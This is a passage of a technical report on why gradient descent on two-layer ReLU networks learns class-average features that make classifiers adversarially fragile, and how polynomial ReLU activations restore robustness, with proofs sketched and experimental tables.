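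Weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty on ‖θ‖² to the loss, also avoids the infinite limit, because it keeps the weights finite. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to detect whether a given example was in a network's training data, shows that weight decay leads to the same equations. If training converges, the gradient of the penalty exactly cancels the gradient of the original loss, so θ is again a weighted sum of the gradients of y_i f(x_i). Every training point now has a positive coefficient, not just those on the margin. The argument that the decoupled network's negative biases are impossible still works, because it only requires the coefficients to be non-negative and not all zero.

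### From training points to Gaussian clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei and colleagues extended the proof from nearly orthogonal training points to nearly orthogonal cluster centres. Their main assumption is the inequality given earlier, which limits k, σ and the inner products between centres. If the number of clusters stays roughly constant as d grows, these inner products can be as large as order d, up to logarithmic factors. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, as long as its length is at most of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, and its component along any fixed direction is small.

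Their first theorem shows that if the training set has at least k ln²(d) examples, then with high probability every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, however many neurons the network has. No method could manage with far fewer examples, because it needs to see at least one from each cluster. Still, the factor ln²(d) amounts to 200 training examples per cluster at d = 1.4 million, which is about the smallest dimension at which their assumption can hold with σ = 1.

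The theorem also limits the size of the training set, though this limit grows faster than any power of d. In a large enough sample, a few points would fall among points of the other class. A network at a KKT point classifies every training point correctly, including those, and nobody knows in general how well such a network does on new data.

Their second theorem concerns robustness. If the same conditions hold and each class contains at least a fraction c of the clusters, there is a vector z, of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)), that can be used to attack the network. Subtracting z from new points of class +1 and adding it to those of class −1 changes the predicted class of nearly all of them. The vector is a multiple of S₊ − S₋, the same direction as the attack on the averaged network.

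Frei and colleagues show that, at KKT points, the coefficients with which a cluster's training points enter the neurons of that cluster's class add up to a total of the same order for all clusters. Both theorems use this fact.

This makes the network accurate. A new point from cluster i has an inner product of about d with the training points in its own cluster, and much smaller inner products with all the others. No other cluster has a much larger total coefficient, and the inequality on k limits the number of clusters, so the many small contributions cannot outweigh the large one.

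Maximising the margin makes the network fragile because the output near a new point depends on all k cluster directions with comparable strength, as in the averaged network.

Unlike the 2022 theorem, this result covers new data as well as training points, and allows many more training points than dimensions. Allowing more training points addresses the possible objection that the fragility might be a side effect of having too few examples to fill the space. The proof also had to change, because some training points in noisy clusters may lie beyond the margin. As σ tends to zero, every cluster shrinks to a single point and the result reduces to the 2022 theorem.

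The theorem does not show that each neuron averages its class's centres. The coefficients could be equal in total even if each neuron pointed at a different cluster, as in the decoupled network without biases. That network is also fragile, with a robust radius of order √(d/k), so the theorem holds in both cases. Finding out which case occurs requires an analysis of training.

### Few clusters and inseparable data

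The bound on the perturbation is informative only when there are many clusters. If k stays fixed as d grows, √(d/k) is a fixed fraction of √d, so the theorem is consistent with a network that is as robust as the geometry allows, up to a constant. Maximising the margin can even give the best possible boundary, as it does for the two training points of Smorodinsky and colleagues, where the problem has only one KKT point. So the fragility comes from maximising the margin over many clusters that share a class, and the theorem is strongest when c²k is large.

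The assumption of Frei and colleagues also makes the data linearly separable, apart from rare exceptions. A flat boundary is fragile on these clusters, so the network may be fragile only because a flat boundary is enough to fit the data. If no flat boundary could separate the classes, the network would have to use its ReLUs to bend the boundary, which might make it more robust. Frei and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their results still hold with far more clusters, when the data are no longer linearly separable.

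*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) analyses convergence and implicit bias for a very small network on data that no linear classifier can separate, including when training uses large steps. The conjecture remains open, because the convergence results do not cover every starting point and the paper's setting is much simpler than a mixture of many clusters.

### Other architectures and optimisers

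The original maximum-margin theorem applies only to homogeneous networks. These include two-layer networks with biases in the hidden layer, but generally not deeper networks with biases or networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to a broad class of "nearly homogeneous" networks, whose departure from exact scaling becomes negligible as the weights grow. This class includes networks with residual connections and networks with many other activation functions. For the extended theorem to apply, the loss must first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. Under further technical conditions, the theorem also covers gradient descent with large steps, not just gradient flow.

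This identifies the optimisation problem that many deeper networks solve in the long run, but the proofs for two-layer networks do not show whether that problem's KKT points are fragile. Those proofs require each weight vector to be a sum of training points, which is possible only for weights that act directly on the input.

Vardi and colleagues also asked whether other optimisation methods might have an implicit bias towards robust networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) makes part of this question more precise by studying Adam and Muon, two widely used alternatives to plain gradient descent, as methods that maximise a margin in which ‖θ‖ may be a norm other than the Euclidean one. The choice of norm could matter a great deal. Averaging keeps the norm small in the table above because Euclidean length obeys Pythagoras's theorem. A norm that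 added up the absolute values of a neuron's weights would remove that advantage when the clusters lie along different coordinates. However, the analysis requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and a bias towards a different margin does not necessarily make a network more robust.

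## Which features does gradient descent learn, and how?

The margin argument leaves open whether each neuron learns the average of its class's cluster centres or just one of them. Li and colleagues followed gradient descent step by step from its random start and proved that every neuron learns the average if the initial weights are small enough.

### The conjecture and the theorem

Min and Vidal had conjectured this in 2024. They considered a two-layer ReLU network without biases, in which gradient flow trains both layers. Their conjecture assumes little noise, a large training set, many neurons, small random initial weights and a long training time. Under these conditions, they expected the trained network to be close to a constant multiple of the averaged network f_avg at every input of a given length. (The constant is necessary because the outputs keep growing during training.)

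They tested the conjecture with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, six in one class and four in the other. The network had 2,000 neurons and initial weights with a standard deviation of only 10^(−7). Over ten runs at each noise level, the trained network stayed close to the averaged network, though the gap widened slightly as the noise increased. The neurons that contributed most to the output all pointed along one of the two class averages.

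Li and colleagues proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting. Their network has biases and m neurons for each class, with output weights fixed at 1/m and −1/m, and they analyse gradient descent with step size η instead of gradient flow. Their main theorem covers any number of steps T from order 1/η up to about exp(√k), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With probability close to 1, the trained network then has three properties:

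1. Its clean accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−Ω(log² d)), where Ω hides a positive constant. The share of mistakes shrinks faster than any power of d.
2. There is a number λ, at least some positive constant, such that the weight vector of every neuron is within o(d^(−1/2)) of λ Σ μ_j/‖μ_j‖². The sum runs over the clusters of the neuron's class, and o(d^(−1/2)) means a distance that becomes negligible compared with 1/√d. Every bias is close to zero.
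3. Its robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is at most exp(−Ω(log² d)), so a perturbation of that length fools it on nearly every input.

The second property is new. Since every centre has squared length d, the sum is S₊/d for class +1 and S₋/d for class −1, so each neuron points along its class average. At any centre of its own class, the neuron receives about λ. An error of o(d^(−1/2)) in the weights barely changes what the neuron receives from an input of length √d. Li and colleagues use this to show also that the network's output is within o(1) of a multiple of f_avg at every input of length √d, as conjectured.

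The third property follows from the attack on the averaged network. With classes of equal size, the proof uses a perturbation of length 4√(d/k), which is four times the critical radius, to leave room for error terms. At a centre of class +1, this perturbation lowers the input to the class +1 neurons from λ to −λ, which switches them off, and raises the input to the class −1 neurons from 0 to 2λ. The perturbation is shorter than the decoupled network's radius of √d/2 only when there are more than 64 clusters.

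### How a neuron comes to point along the average

The proof begins by splitting each weight vector into parts. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training points to it, and each training point x_i is a cluster centre plus noise ξ_i. At any step, the weight vector of a neuron is therefore

w = w(0) + Σ_j λ_j μ_j/‖μ_j‖² + Σ_i ν_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²,

where w(0) is its random start. The multiples λ_j and ν_i all begin at zero. The neuron has learned the average if the λ_j are equal for all clusters of its own class and close to zero for the rest.

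For a neuron of class +1 and a cluster j of the same class, each step of gradient descent changes λ_j by

λ_j ← λ_j + (η/(nm)) ‖μ_j‖² Σ g_i.

The sum runs over the training points in cluster j on which the neuron is active. For a cluster of class −1, the added term has a minus sign. A training point's pull, g_i = 1/(1 + e^(q_i)) with q_i = y_i f(x_i), measures how strongly the point affects the weights. It is 1/2 when the network's output on the point is zero and approaches 0 as the network classifies the point correctly by a larger margin.

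The noise multiples follow the same rule, except that ν_i grows only through its own point x_i. Because each noise vector is about as long as the centre, λ_j is roughly the sum of the ν_i in its cluster. In a cluster of 100 points, each ν_i is therefore about a hundredth of λ_j. The neuron learns mostly the centre because all the points in the cluster share it, whereas each point has its own noise.

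If the clusters have equal numbers of points, the update rule lets one λ_j outgrow another only if the neuron is active on more points in one cluster than in the other, or if the points in one cluster have larger pulls. Li and colleagues rule out both possibilities.

At the start, the neuron points in a random direction and is active on some of the points in every cluster, though the share varies between clusters. With σ = 1, that share is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at least about 1/(3m²) for every neuron and cluster. All outputs are close to zero, so every pull is about 1/2. Since every share is also positive, the first step adds a positive multiple of every centre in the neuron's own class and subtracts a positive multiple of every centre in the other class.

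The initial weights are tiny, so this step outweighs them. From then on, the neuron is active on every training point of its own class. The subtracted multiples tend to switch the neuron off on points of the other class, and a point that does not activate a neuron has no further effect on it. The multiples for the other class therefore stay close to zero.

The pulls stay nearly equal because imbalances correct themselves. If the network's output is weaker on one cluster, the points in that cluster have a smaller q, so their pull is larger and their q catches up. The ratio of two points' pulls is at most e^Δ, where Δ is the difference between their values of q. Li and colleagues prove by induction over the training steps that Δ stays close to zero for every pair of training points, extending a method that Kou and colleagues used for data with a single feature. The induction has to cover activity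 and balance together because each helps maintain the other.

Every cluster in a class now adds nearly the same amount to every neuron of that class at every step. The λ_j all grow together, roughly as ln(ηT), because the amounts added shrink exponentially as the outputs grow. Their common value is the λ in the theorem.

This also explains why training does not produce the biases that a robust network needs. A bias follows the same update rule as a weight vector, with 1 in place of the input x_i, so it changes by the sum of the λ_j divided by d. With five clusters in each class and d = 3,072, it ends up at about +0.0016λ. On the same scale, the decoupled network uses a bias of −λ/2.

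### An example with two clusters

Suppose clusters A and B both belong to class +1 and a single neuron serves both. We ignore the noise after the first step, and we choose the step size so that when the neuron is active on all of a cluster's points, each step adds exactly that cluster's pull to its multiple.

At the start, the neuron happens to be active on 90% of A's points and 20% of B's. Every pull is 0.5. The first step therefore gives λ_A = 0.45 and λ_B = 0.10, so the neuron now points almost directly at A.

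From the second step on, the neuron is active on all the points. A's points have a pull of 1/(1 + e^0.45) = 0.39 and B's have a pull of 1/(1 + e^0.10) = 0.48, so B gains more than A at the second step and at every later one.

| Steps taken | λ_A | λ_B | Angle between w and μ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 13° |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 34° |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 39° |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 42° |
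| 10 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 44° |

The average of the two centres lies at 45°.

In a network with many neurons, the pull of a point depends on the neurons' combined output, so it does not correct the imbalance of any particular neuron. But once every neuron of the class is active on all the points, these neurons all receive identical additions. A neuron that started with an imbalance keeps it while its multiples grow, so the imbalance matters less and less and the neuron still turns towards the average.

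### The synthetic experiment

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with five clusters in each class and 1,000 training points. The network had ten neurons, as many as the decoupled network would need. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.00001, the step size was 0.001, and training lasted 100 steps.

They then computed the cosine of the angle between each weight vector and each cluster centre. For each neuron, the cosines with the five centres of its own class were nearly equal, and clearly larger than those with the other five. A neuron that points along the average of five orthogonal centres has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them. In a decoupled network, a neuron would have a cosine of 1 with one centre and 0 with the others.

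The update rule explains why 100 steps are enough. At the start, a neuron's value on a training point is typically about 0.0008 in size. The first step adds about 0.015 on average for points of the neuron's own class, roughly 20 times as much. If the pulls stay equal, λ reaches about 1.7 by the end. The uneven first step leaves differences of at most about 0.03 between a neuron's multiples, which is too small to turn the neuron far from the average.

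Li and colleagues then varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values tested | Effect on averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training points | 1,000; 10,000; 50,000 | Remains |
| Strength of the centres relative to the noise | 0.5; 1; 2 | Remains |
| Cosine between different centres | 0.00001; 0.001; 0.009 | Remains |
| Shortest and longest centre, relative to √d | 1.0 and 1.0; 0.8 and 1.2; 0.6 and 1.4 | Remains |
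| Step size | 0.01; 0.001; 0.0001 | Needs a small value |
| Standard deviation of initial weights | 0.001; 0.0001; 0.00001 | Needs a small value |

The most important result for explaining fragility is that the neurons still learn the average with 50,000 training points. Each cluster then has about 5,000 points, which is plenty to locate its centre accurately, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

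The effect of the initial weights fits the proof. When the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.001, a weight vector starts with a length of about 0.055 and 100 steps of training add a vector of length about 0.07, so the random start makes up a large part of the final weights. It also has more influence on which points activate the neuron, because the neuron's initial value on a training point is about 0.08 in size, well above the 0.015 that the first step adds. This effect might partly disappear with longer training, since only the learned part keeps growing.

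The effect of the step size is harder to explain. It may arise because the uneven additions from the first step grow in proportion to the step size, and later steps do not remove them from individual neurons.

The experiment tests only centres that are nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.009 corresponds to an angle of 89.5°. For centres of length √d, it gives an inner product of about 28, which is only half the standard deviation of the noise's inner product with a centre. The experiment therefore confirms that averaging does not require exact orthogonality, but it does not cover clusters that point in noticeably similar directions.

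The test of centre lengths covers a wider range, with the longest centre up to 2.3 times as long as the shortest. Here the balance between pulls produces a weighted average of the centres. Equal outputs require equal λ_j, and the theorem's formula divides each centre by its squared length, so a longer centre contributes less to the weight vector.

### How far the theorem is from the experiment

The theorem requires d to be at least of order k^10 and n at least of order k^7. The step size must be at most of order 1/d², and the variance of the initial weights at most of order η/k^5. Li and colleagues say that they chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and that weaker ones may be enough.

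If the unstated constants are 1, the conditions require 10 billion dimensions and 10 million training points for ten clusters. The experiment had 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 points, and its step size was about 10,000 times too large. Only the network's width and the size of its initial weights met the conditions.

The proof's bound is too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiment. It would limit the difference between two training points' values of q to about 3,800, but the values are around 1.7. With ten clusters, bringing the bound below 1 would take about 500 billion dimensions. Averaging appears in the experiment anyway, so the theorem's conditions are far stronger than necessary. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence for averaging comes from experiments, while the theorem describes the mechanism.

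The margin theorem for clusters makes weaker assumptions. With σ = 1, it requires at least about 1.4 million dimensions. At that dimension, the condition d ≥ k^10 would allow only four clusters, too few for averaging to reduce robustness.

### Training the second layer

Li and colleagues fix the output weights, which gradient descent normally trains too. The gradient for w_j is proportional to the output weight a_j, so training a_j changes how fast neuron j learns. Some neurons can then grow much faster than others, and the proof does not cover this case.

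Min and Vidal trained both layers in their 2024 experiments and still found averages, so fixing the second layer does not seem essential. Their 2025 follow-up also suggests this. In it, they trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 200 on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, with 12 clusters in one class and 8 in the other. Both this network and a four-layer network were much less robust than the best possible classifier. But the comparison measured robustness rather than weight directions, so the deeper network could have been fragile for a different reason.

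*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) also proves which directions a network learns, for a simpler kind of data. Any two training points have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they belong to opposite classes. The networks have two layers and no biases, and gradient flow trains both layers from small initial weights. Under some further conditions on those weights, training approaches a network in which each class uses a single direction, the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the points of that class is as large as possible. For orthogonal points of equal length, that vector points along their average.

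As a result, the hidden layer responds to every training point in a class with the same pattern of activity, varying only in strength. Min and colleagues treat this as a form of neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer of a trained network responds almost identically to every example of a class. The hidden layer therefore no longer records which cluster a training point came from.

Their theorem does not cover the Gaussian clusters, because points from different clusters have small inner products of either sign. It does show that all the neurons of a class can end up pointing in one direction even when the second layer is trained.

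### Does the optimiser matter?

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Two dimensions of the data carry information about the class. Class +1 has two clusters, one above and one below the positive half of the horizontal axis, and class −1 has one cluster on the negative half. The average of the two class +1 centres therefore lies on the horizontal axis.

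They fixed the output weights and used no biases. For their theorems, they assumed unlimited data and a linear loss, −q, which gives every point the same pull throughout training. They therefore did not need the self-correcting balance in the proof by Li and colleagues.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that if the clusters are far enough apart, gradient flow turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis. The neurons of class +1 therefore learn the average of that class's two cluster centres, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line.

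Sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its running averages, gives a different result. It replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, so all the weights move by the same amount. A class +1 neuron that starts above the axis has a gradient with a large horizontal entry and a smaller vertical one. Gradient descent moves this neuron mostly horizontally, but sign gradient descent moves it equally far in both directions. The neuron ends up on the upward diagonal, on the same side as the upper cluster, while neurons that start below the axis end up on the downward diagonal. The boundary then bends around the clusters. In a simulation with 100 neurons, Adam produced the same three directions.

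Averaging therefore depends partly on gradient descent, not just on the data and the network. But this example has only three clusters, and the direction that separates the two class +1 clusters is a coordinate axis. Sign gradient descent depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the data could change its result. The theorems also do not measure how robust the network is to the best attack, and they do not show that Adam would separate many clusters in high dimensions.

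### Averaging as a temporary stage

In some problems, neurons first learn an average and separate later. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a regression problem in which a network with two ReLU neurons learns to reproduce the output of another such network, called the teacher. The inputs come from a single Gaussian, the angle between the teacher's two weight vectors is at most 90°, and training minimises the squared error.

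Starting from small weights, both neurons first turn towards the average of the teacher's two directions, because this direction reduces the error fastest while the weights are small. The same is true for a teacher with any number of neurons if the angles between them are all equal and at most 90°.

Two neurons that both point along the average cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. They approach a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small changes to the weights would still reduce the error. From typical starting points, the neurons eventually leave the saddle point, and each ends up matching one of the teacher's neurons.

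In the classification problem, nothing similar forces the neurons apart, because the averaged network can already bring the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. Class labels also don't distinguish between clusters of the same class, whereas the teacher's numerical outputs contain information about its two separate directions. It is therefore plausible that averaging on clusters persists with further training, although the theorem by Li, Pan and colleagues covers only a limited number of steps.

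### Comparison with the margin argument

The two arguments differ most clearly in which stage of training they describe. The margin theorem describes the limit of infinite training, which networks approach very slowly. Averaging appears after on the order of 1/η steps, as soon as λ reaches a constant size.

The two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues shows why convergence can be slow. The distance between the boundary and its best position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, while its denominator grows only like ln(t). A neuron that learns an average has a similar imbalance from its first step, and its multiples also grow logarithmically. But tiny initial weights and a small step size make this imbalance tiny, so the neuron points almost exactly along the average long before the logarithm becomes large.

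The margin argument of Vardi and colleagues works for any initial weights, provided that training succeeds. Li and colleagues instead assume small initial weights and prove that training then succeeds.

Only the step-by-step analysis gives the direction of every neuron. Each neuron learns a combination of all the cluster centres in its class, because it is active on all of their points and the clusters contribute equally to its gradient. To make neurons learn separate centres, a change to training has to break one of these two conditions, for instance by using an activation function that gives more weight to the clusters nearest to a neuron's direction, or labels that identify the clusters.

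## Does a different activation function give a robust network?

Training can produce a robust network if each neuron responds only weakly to inputs far from its direction. In 2024, Min and Vidal introduced an activation function with this property, the polynomial ReLU or pReLU. A year later they proved that, on Gaussian clusters with little noise, gradient flow with pReLU finds a classifier that withstands perturbations almost as large as any classifier can withstand. The same function makes a small network for handwritten digits more robust. But the neurons in that network do not learn the individual digits, so that gain needs another explanation.

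### The polynomial ReLU

A hidden neuron with weight vector w now outputs

[ReLU(w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where p is a fixed number of at least 1. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. The network has two layers as before and no biases.

Let φ be the angle between w and x. If x has length 1, then w·x = ‖w‖ cos φ, and the neuron's output equals

ReLU(w·x) · cos^(p−1) φ.

The second factor shrinks a neuron's output as the angle between the neuron and the input grows. It leaves the ReLU output unchanged when the neuron points straight at the input. At p = 3, it reduces that output to a quarter at 60° and to 3% at 80°.

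If an input's length isn't 1, the output has an extra factor of ‖x‖^(p−1), which can make it vanish or explode. Min and Vidal therefore scale real data to length 1 before training, and their theory uses cluster centres of length 1. The formulas in this section also use length 1, but the perturbation lengths are for centres of length √d, as in the rest of this report.

### How a neuron chooses its direction

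Training from very small weights has two phases. In the alignment phase, the network's output is close to zero on every training point, so all the points have the same influence on the loss, and the neurons change direction while their weights stay small. In the fitting phase, the neurons keep their directions and grow until the network fits the data. Smaller initial weights make the alignment phase longer, but only logarithmically.

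Suppose that the training set consists of just the k cluster centres x_1, …, x_k, with classes y_1, …, y_k. Min and Vidal show that during the alignment phase a neuron of class +1 turns towards

Σ y_i x_i · p · cos^(p−1) φ_i,

where φ_i is the angle between the neuron and x_i, and the sum runs over the centres that activate the neuron. Centres of class +1 attract the neuron and centres of class −1 repel it. (For a neuron of class −1, the signs are reversed.) With p = 1, every active centre has the same weight in the sum, whatever its angle. With a larger p, nearby centres count for more.

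For example, a neuron can lie between two perpendicular centres A and B of class +1, 30° from A and 60° from B.

| p | Weight of A | Weight of B | Direction of the pull, measured from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 30° |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 18° |

With p = 1, the pull points along the average of the two centres, so the neuron turns away from A until it is 45° from A. With p = 2, the pull points along the neuron, so the neuron does not turn. With p = 3, the neuron turns towards A, and the pull moves closer to A as well. Once the neuron is 18° from A, the pull is 6° from A. A neuron that starts nearer to B ends up at B instead, and only one that starts at exactly 45° stays on the average.

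Min and Vidal's theorem on alignment extends this to any number of centres. When a neuron is close to the average of its class but not exactly on it, training turns it towards the average if p = 1 and away from it if p is at least 3. If p is at least 3, training also turns a neuron that is already close to a single centre of its class closer to that centre.

The theorem requires every training point to lie exactly at a centre. It also covers only the alignment phase and only neurons near one of these directions, so it does not prove that every neuron reaches a centre.

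When p is very large, training stalls because the initial gradient is almost zero. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every centre. For d = 1,000, a typical cosine is about 0.03, so a centre's weight in the sum starts at 1 for p = 1, about 0.003 for p = 3 and about 3 × 10^(−13) for p = 10. Min and Vidal's conjecture that neurons learn single centres therefore covers p from 3 up to a limit they do not specify.

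### The robustness of the resulting classifier

If every neuron points at a single centre and all the clusters contribute equally, the network computes

f_p(x) = Σ y_j [ReLU(μ_j·x)]^p.

For p = 1, this is the decoupled network without biases, which is fragile. For p ≥ 2, Min and Vidal prove that the critical radius is √(d/2), the distance at which every classifier must fail on many points. In their units, where the centres have length 1, this radius is √2/2 (about 0.71), compared with 1/√k for the averaged network.

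The power has much the same effect as the negative biases in the robust ReLU network, because it makes small numbers much smaller. In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and 16 clusters, a perturbation of length 25 brings the averaged network's output to zero. With p = 3, the same perturbation lowers the active neuron's output only from 1 to 0.9375³, or about 0.82, while the outputs of the other class's eight neurons add up to 8 × 0.0625³, or about 0.002.

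When p is greater than 2, an attacker gains nothing by spreading the perturbation over many clusters. The best attack moves the input halfway towards one cluster of the other class, which takes a perturbation of length 70.7. The decoupled ReLU network with biases fails at a perturbation of length 50.

Min and Vidal give another explanation for the classifier's robustness. The sign of f_p depends on which class has the larger sum of p-th powers. As p grows, the largest term dominates each sum, so the classifier behaves more like a rule that picks the nearest centre.

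These results require d/σ² to be much larger than k² ln k, which is about 230 for ten clusters. The noise does not have to be small if d is large enough.

The directions of the neurons still matter. Cubing the two outputs of the averaged network would leave its boundary unchanged, because cubing does not change which of two positive numbers is larger, so an attacker could fool the network just as easily.

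### Tests on synthetic clusters

Min and Vidal repeated their ten-cluster experiment with the p = 3 activation instead of ReLU. The trained networks were close to a constant multiple of f_3. The neurons that contributed most each pointed at a single centre, and every centre had its own neurons.

They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the allowed length. The network with p = 3 was much more robust than the ReLU network. For ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the theory gives a critical radius of 22.4 for the network with p = 3 and 10 for the ReLU network. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, as the theory predicts, while the network with p = 3 remained robust.

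### A proof for noisy clusters

The 2025 paper proves that gradient flow finds this classifier from noisy data, without any adversarial examples in the training set. Min and Vidal presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The theorem holds for every p greater than 2, under these conditions:

- The noise σ is below a small constant. Both d and the number of training points per cluster are at least of order 1/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors.
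- Every cluster has the same number of training points, and the loss is the squared error.
- The initial weights are very small, and each neuron's output weight has the same size as its weight vector.
- Each neuron starts clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others, or clearly away from all of them. Every centre has at least one neuron that starts closest to it.

Under these conditions, during part of training, the network's output differs from f_p by at most about σ² at every input of length 1. The network then withstands perturbations of size up to √(d/2), minus a term of order σ^(2/p)√d, on nearly all new points.

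The proof follows the two phases. Let c be the cosine between a neuron and the centre that was nearest to it at the start. Apart from small errors due to noise and the initial weights, c grows at a rate of at least order p·c^(p−1)(1 − c²), which is positive until c reaches 1. The neuron therefore turns until it points almost exactly at that centre.

Let z be the sum of the squared lengths of all the neurons at one centre. In the second phase, z approximately obeys dz/dt = z(1 − z), so it grows exponentially at first and then levels off at 1, where the network's output at that centre is correct. Each group of neurons fits its own cluster almost independently of the others, whereas with ReLU every neuron in a class helps fit all of that class's clusters.

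### How far the proof reaches

The small-noise requirement excludes σ = 1, the noise level at which ReLU networks provably learn averages, so the two theorems do not apply to exactly the same data. The experiments compare the activation functions on the same data, but mostly at lower noise levels, such as σ = 0.1.

The initial weights have to be of order σ^(8k), which is 10^(−80) for σ = 0.1 and k = 10 clusters if the unstated constants are 1. Min and Vidal got the predicted result with initial weights of about 10^(−7).

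Random initial weights also violate the condition on starting directions, because a random neuron is almost equally far from every centre. The centre it aligns with may then depend on the particular training points. To test whether this matters, Min and Vidal trained one network from random weights and another whose neurons they had first nudged towards the centres. Both converged to f_3 in a few hundred steps, though the neurons took longer to align in the randomly initialised network.

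Every centre also needs a neuron that aligns with it, so a network with exactly one neuron per cluster would probably miss some clusters. For a related regression problem, *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, Bendjeddou and Hsu, 2025) proves that on the order of k ln k neurons are enough to find all k directions with high probability.

The guaranteed radius is conservative. For p = 3, a network whose output is within 0.001 of f_3 has a proven radius of only 0.31√d, slightly less than the true radius of the averaged network with ten clusters. The output would have to be within about 0.00002 of f_3 to guarantee a radius of 0.6√d.

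The theorem also doesn't fully cover the logistic loss. The analysis of the alignment phase still applies, but the equation for neuron growth becomes harder to solve. In addition, the theorem covers training only up to a finite time.

### Why the formula divides by the length of the weights

Min and Vidal also trained a pReLU network with p = 3 in the 20-cluster experiment where two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks were fragile. The pReLU network was nearly as robust as the best possible classifier, but it lost its robustness when the variance of the initial weights was 0.25 instead of 0.0001. A linear classifier and a network with the tanh activation function were both fragile.

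The failure of the plain polynomial ReLU, [ReLU(w·x)]³, which omits the division by ‖w‖², was more surprising. A network with this activation can compute exactly the same functions as a pReLU network, since its output weights can absorb the missing factor. Yet training produced a fragile classifier even from small initial weights. Min and Vidal conclude that how a network represents functions affects which one gradient descent learns.

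The margin argument may provide a more specific reason. Long training tends to produce networks with small ‖θ‖², the sum of all squared weights. Suppose a class has k₊ clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, and the network must output 1 at each centre. The network can use one neuron along the average of the centres or a separate neuron for each centre. The table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² for each choice, where C depends only on p.

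| Activation | One neuron on the average | One neuron per centre |
|---|---|---|
| pReLU | 2k₊^(p/2) | 2k₊ |
| Plain polynomial ReLU | C·k₊^(p/(p+1)) | C·k₊ |

With pReLU, averaging needs less weight than separate neurons when p is below 2 and more when p is above 2. For 12 clusters and p = 3, averaging needs 83 and separate neurons need 24. With the plain polynomial, averaging needs less weight than separate neurons for every p. For the same 12 clusters, averaging needs 6.4C and separate neurons need 12C.

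This matches the experimental results but does not prove that the margin caused them, because training may not find the network with the smallest weights.

### When the centres are not orthogonal

The theorems assume that the centres are exactly at right angles, and averaging can return when they are not. Simsek and colleagues study a regression problem with k directions, where every pair has the same inner product β. When β is small, the average of the directions is a saddle point, which training can leave. Once β exceeds c/(c + k), where c is a constant, the average becomes a minimum, and neurons can get stuck there.

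The formula for the pull on a pReLU neuron gives a limit of the same form. Suppose that the k₊ centres of one class all have cosine β with one another and are orthogonal to the centres of the other class. For p of at least 2, the average then attracts nearby neurons once β exceeds

(p − 2)/(k₊ + p − 2).

For p = 3 and five clusters, the limit is 1/6, which corresponds to an angle of about 80° between centres. For 50 clusters it is 1/51, or about 89°. Less correlation is therefore needed to exceed the limit as the number of clusters grows, which is also when averaging does the most damage. A larger p raises the limit but weakens the gradient at the start of training. Exceeding the limit suggests a risk of failure but doesn't establish it, because neurons that start far from the average may still learn single centres.

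### Tests on handwritten digits

Min and Vidal tested pReLU on real images by training networks with 500 neurons to decide whether a handwritten digit from MNIST is even or odd. Each class contains five digits, which might act as its clusters. They subtracted the average training image from every image and scaled the result to length 1. Two images of the same digit then usually have a large positive cosine, while images of different digits have a small or negative one.

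The experiments used Adam for 50 epochs, with initial weights of ordinary size. Networks with a larger p were more robust to attacks that change every pixel by a limited amount, and those with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

Min and Vidal give exact figures for networks trained with the same procedure on the original task of recognising all ten digits. The table shows the percentage of test images that these networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

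| Limit on the attack | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Change of 0.05 in each pixel | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Change of 0.1 in each pixel | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Euclidean length 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Euclidean length 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| Total change of 5 over all pixels | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
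| Total change of 10 over all pixels | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Robustness improves a lot, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the network with p = 4 is still far from robust, since a perturbation of length 2 can make it misclassify about three images in four.

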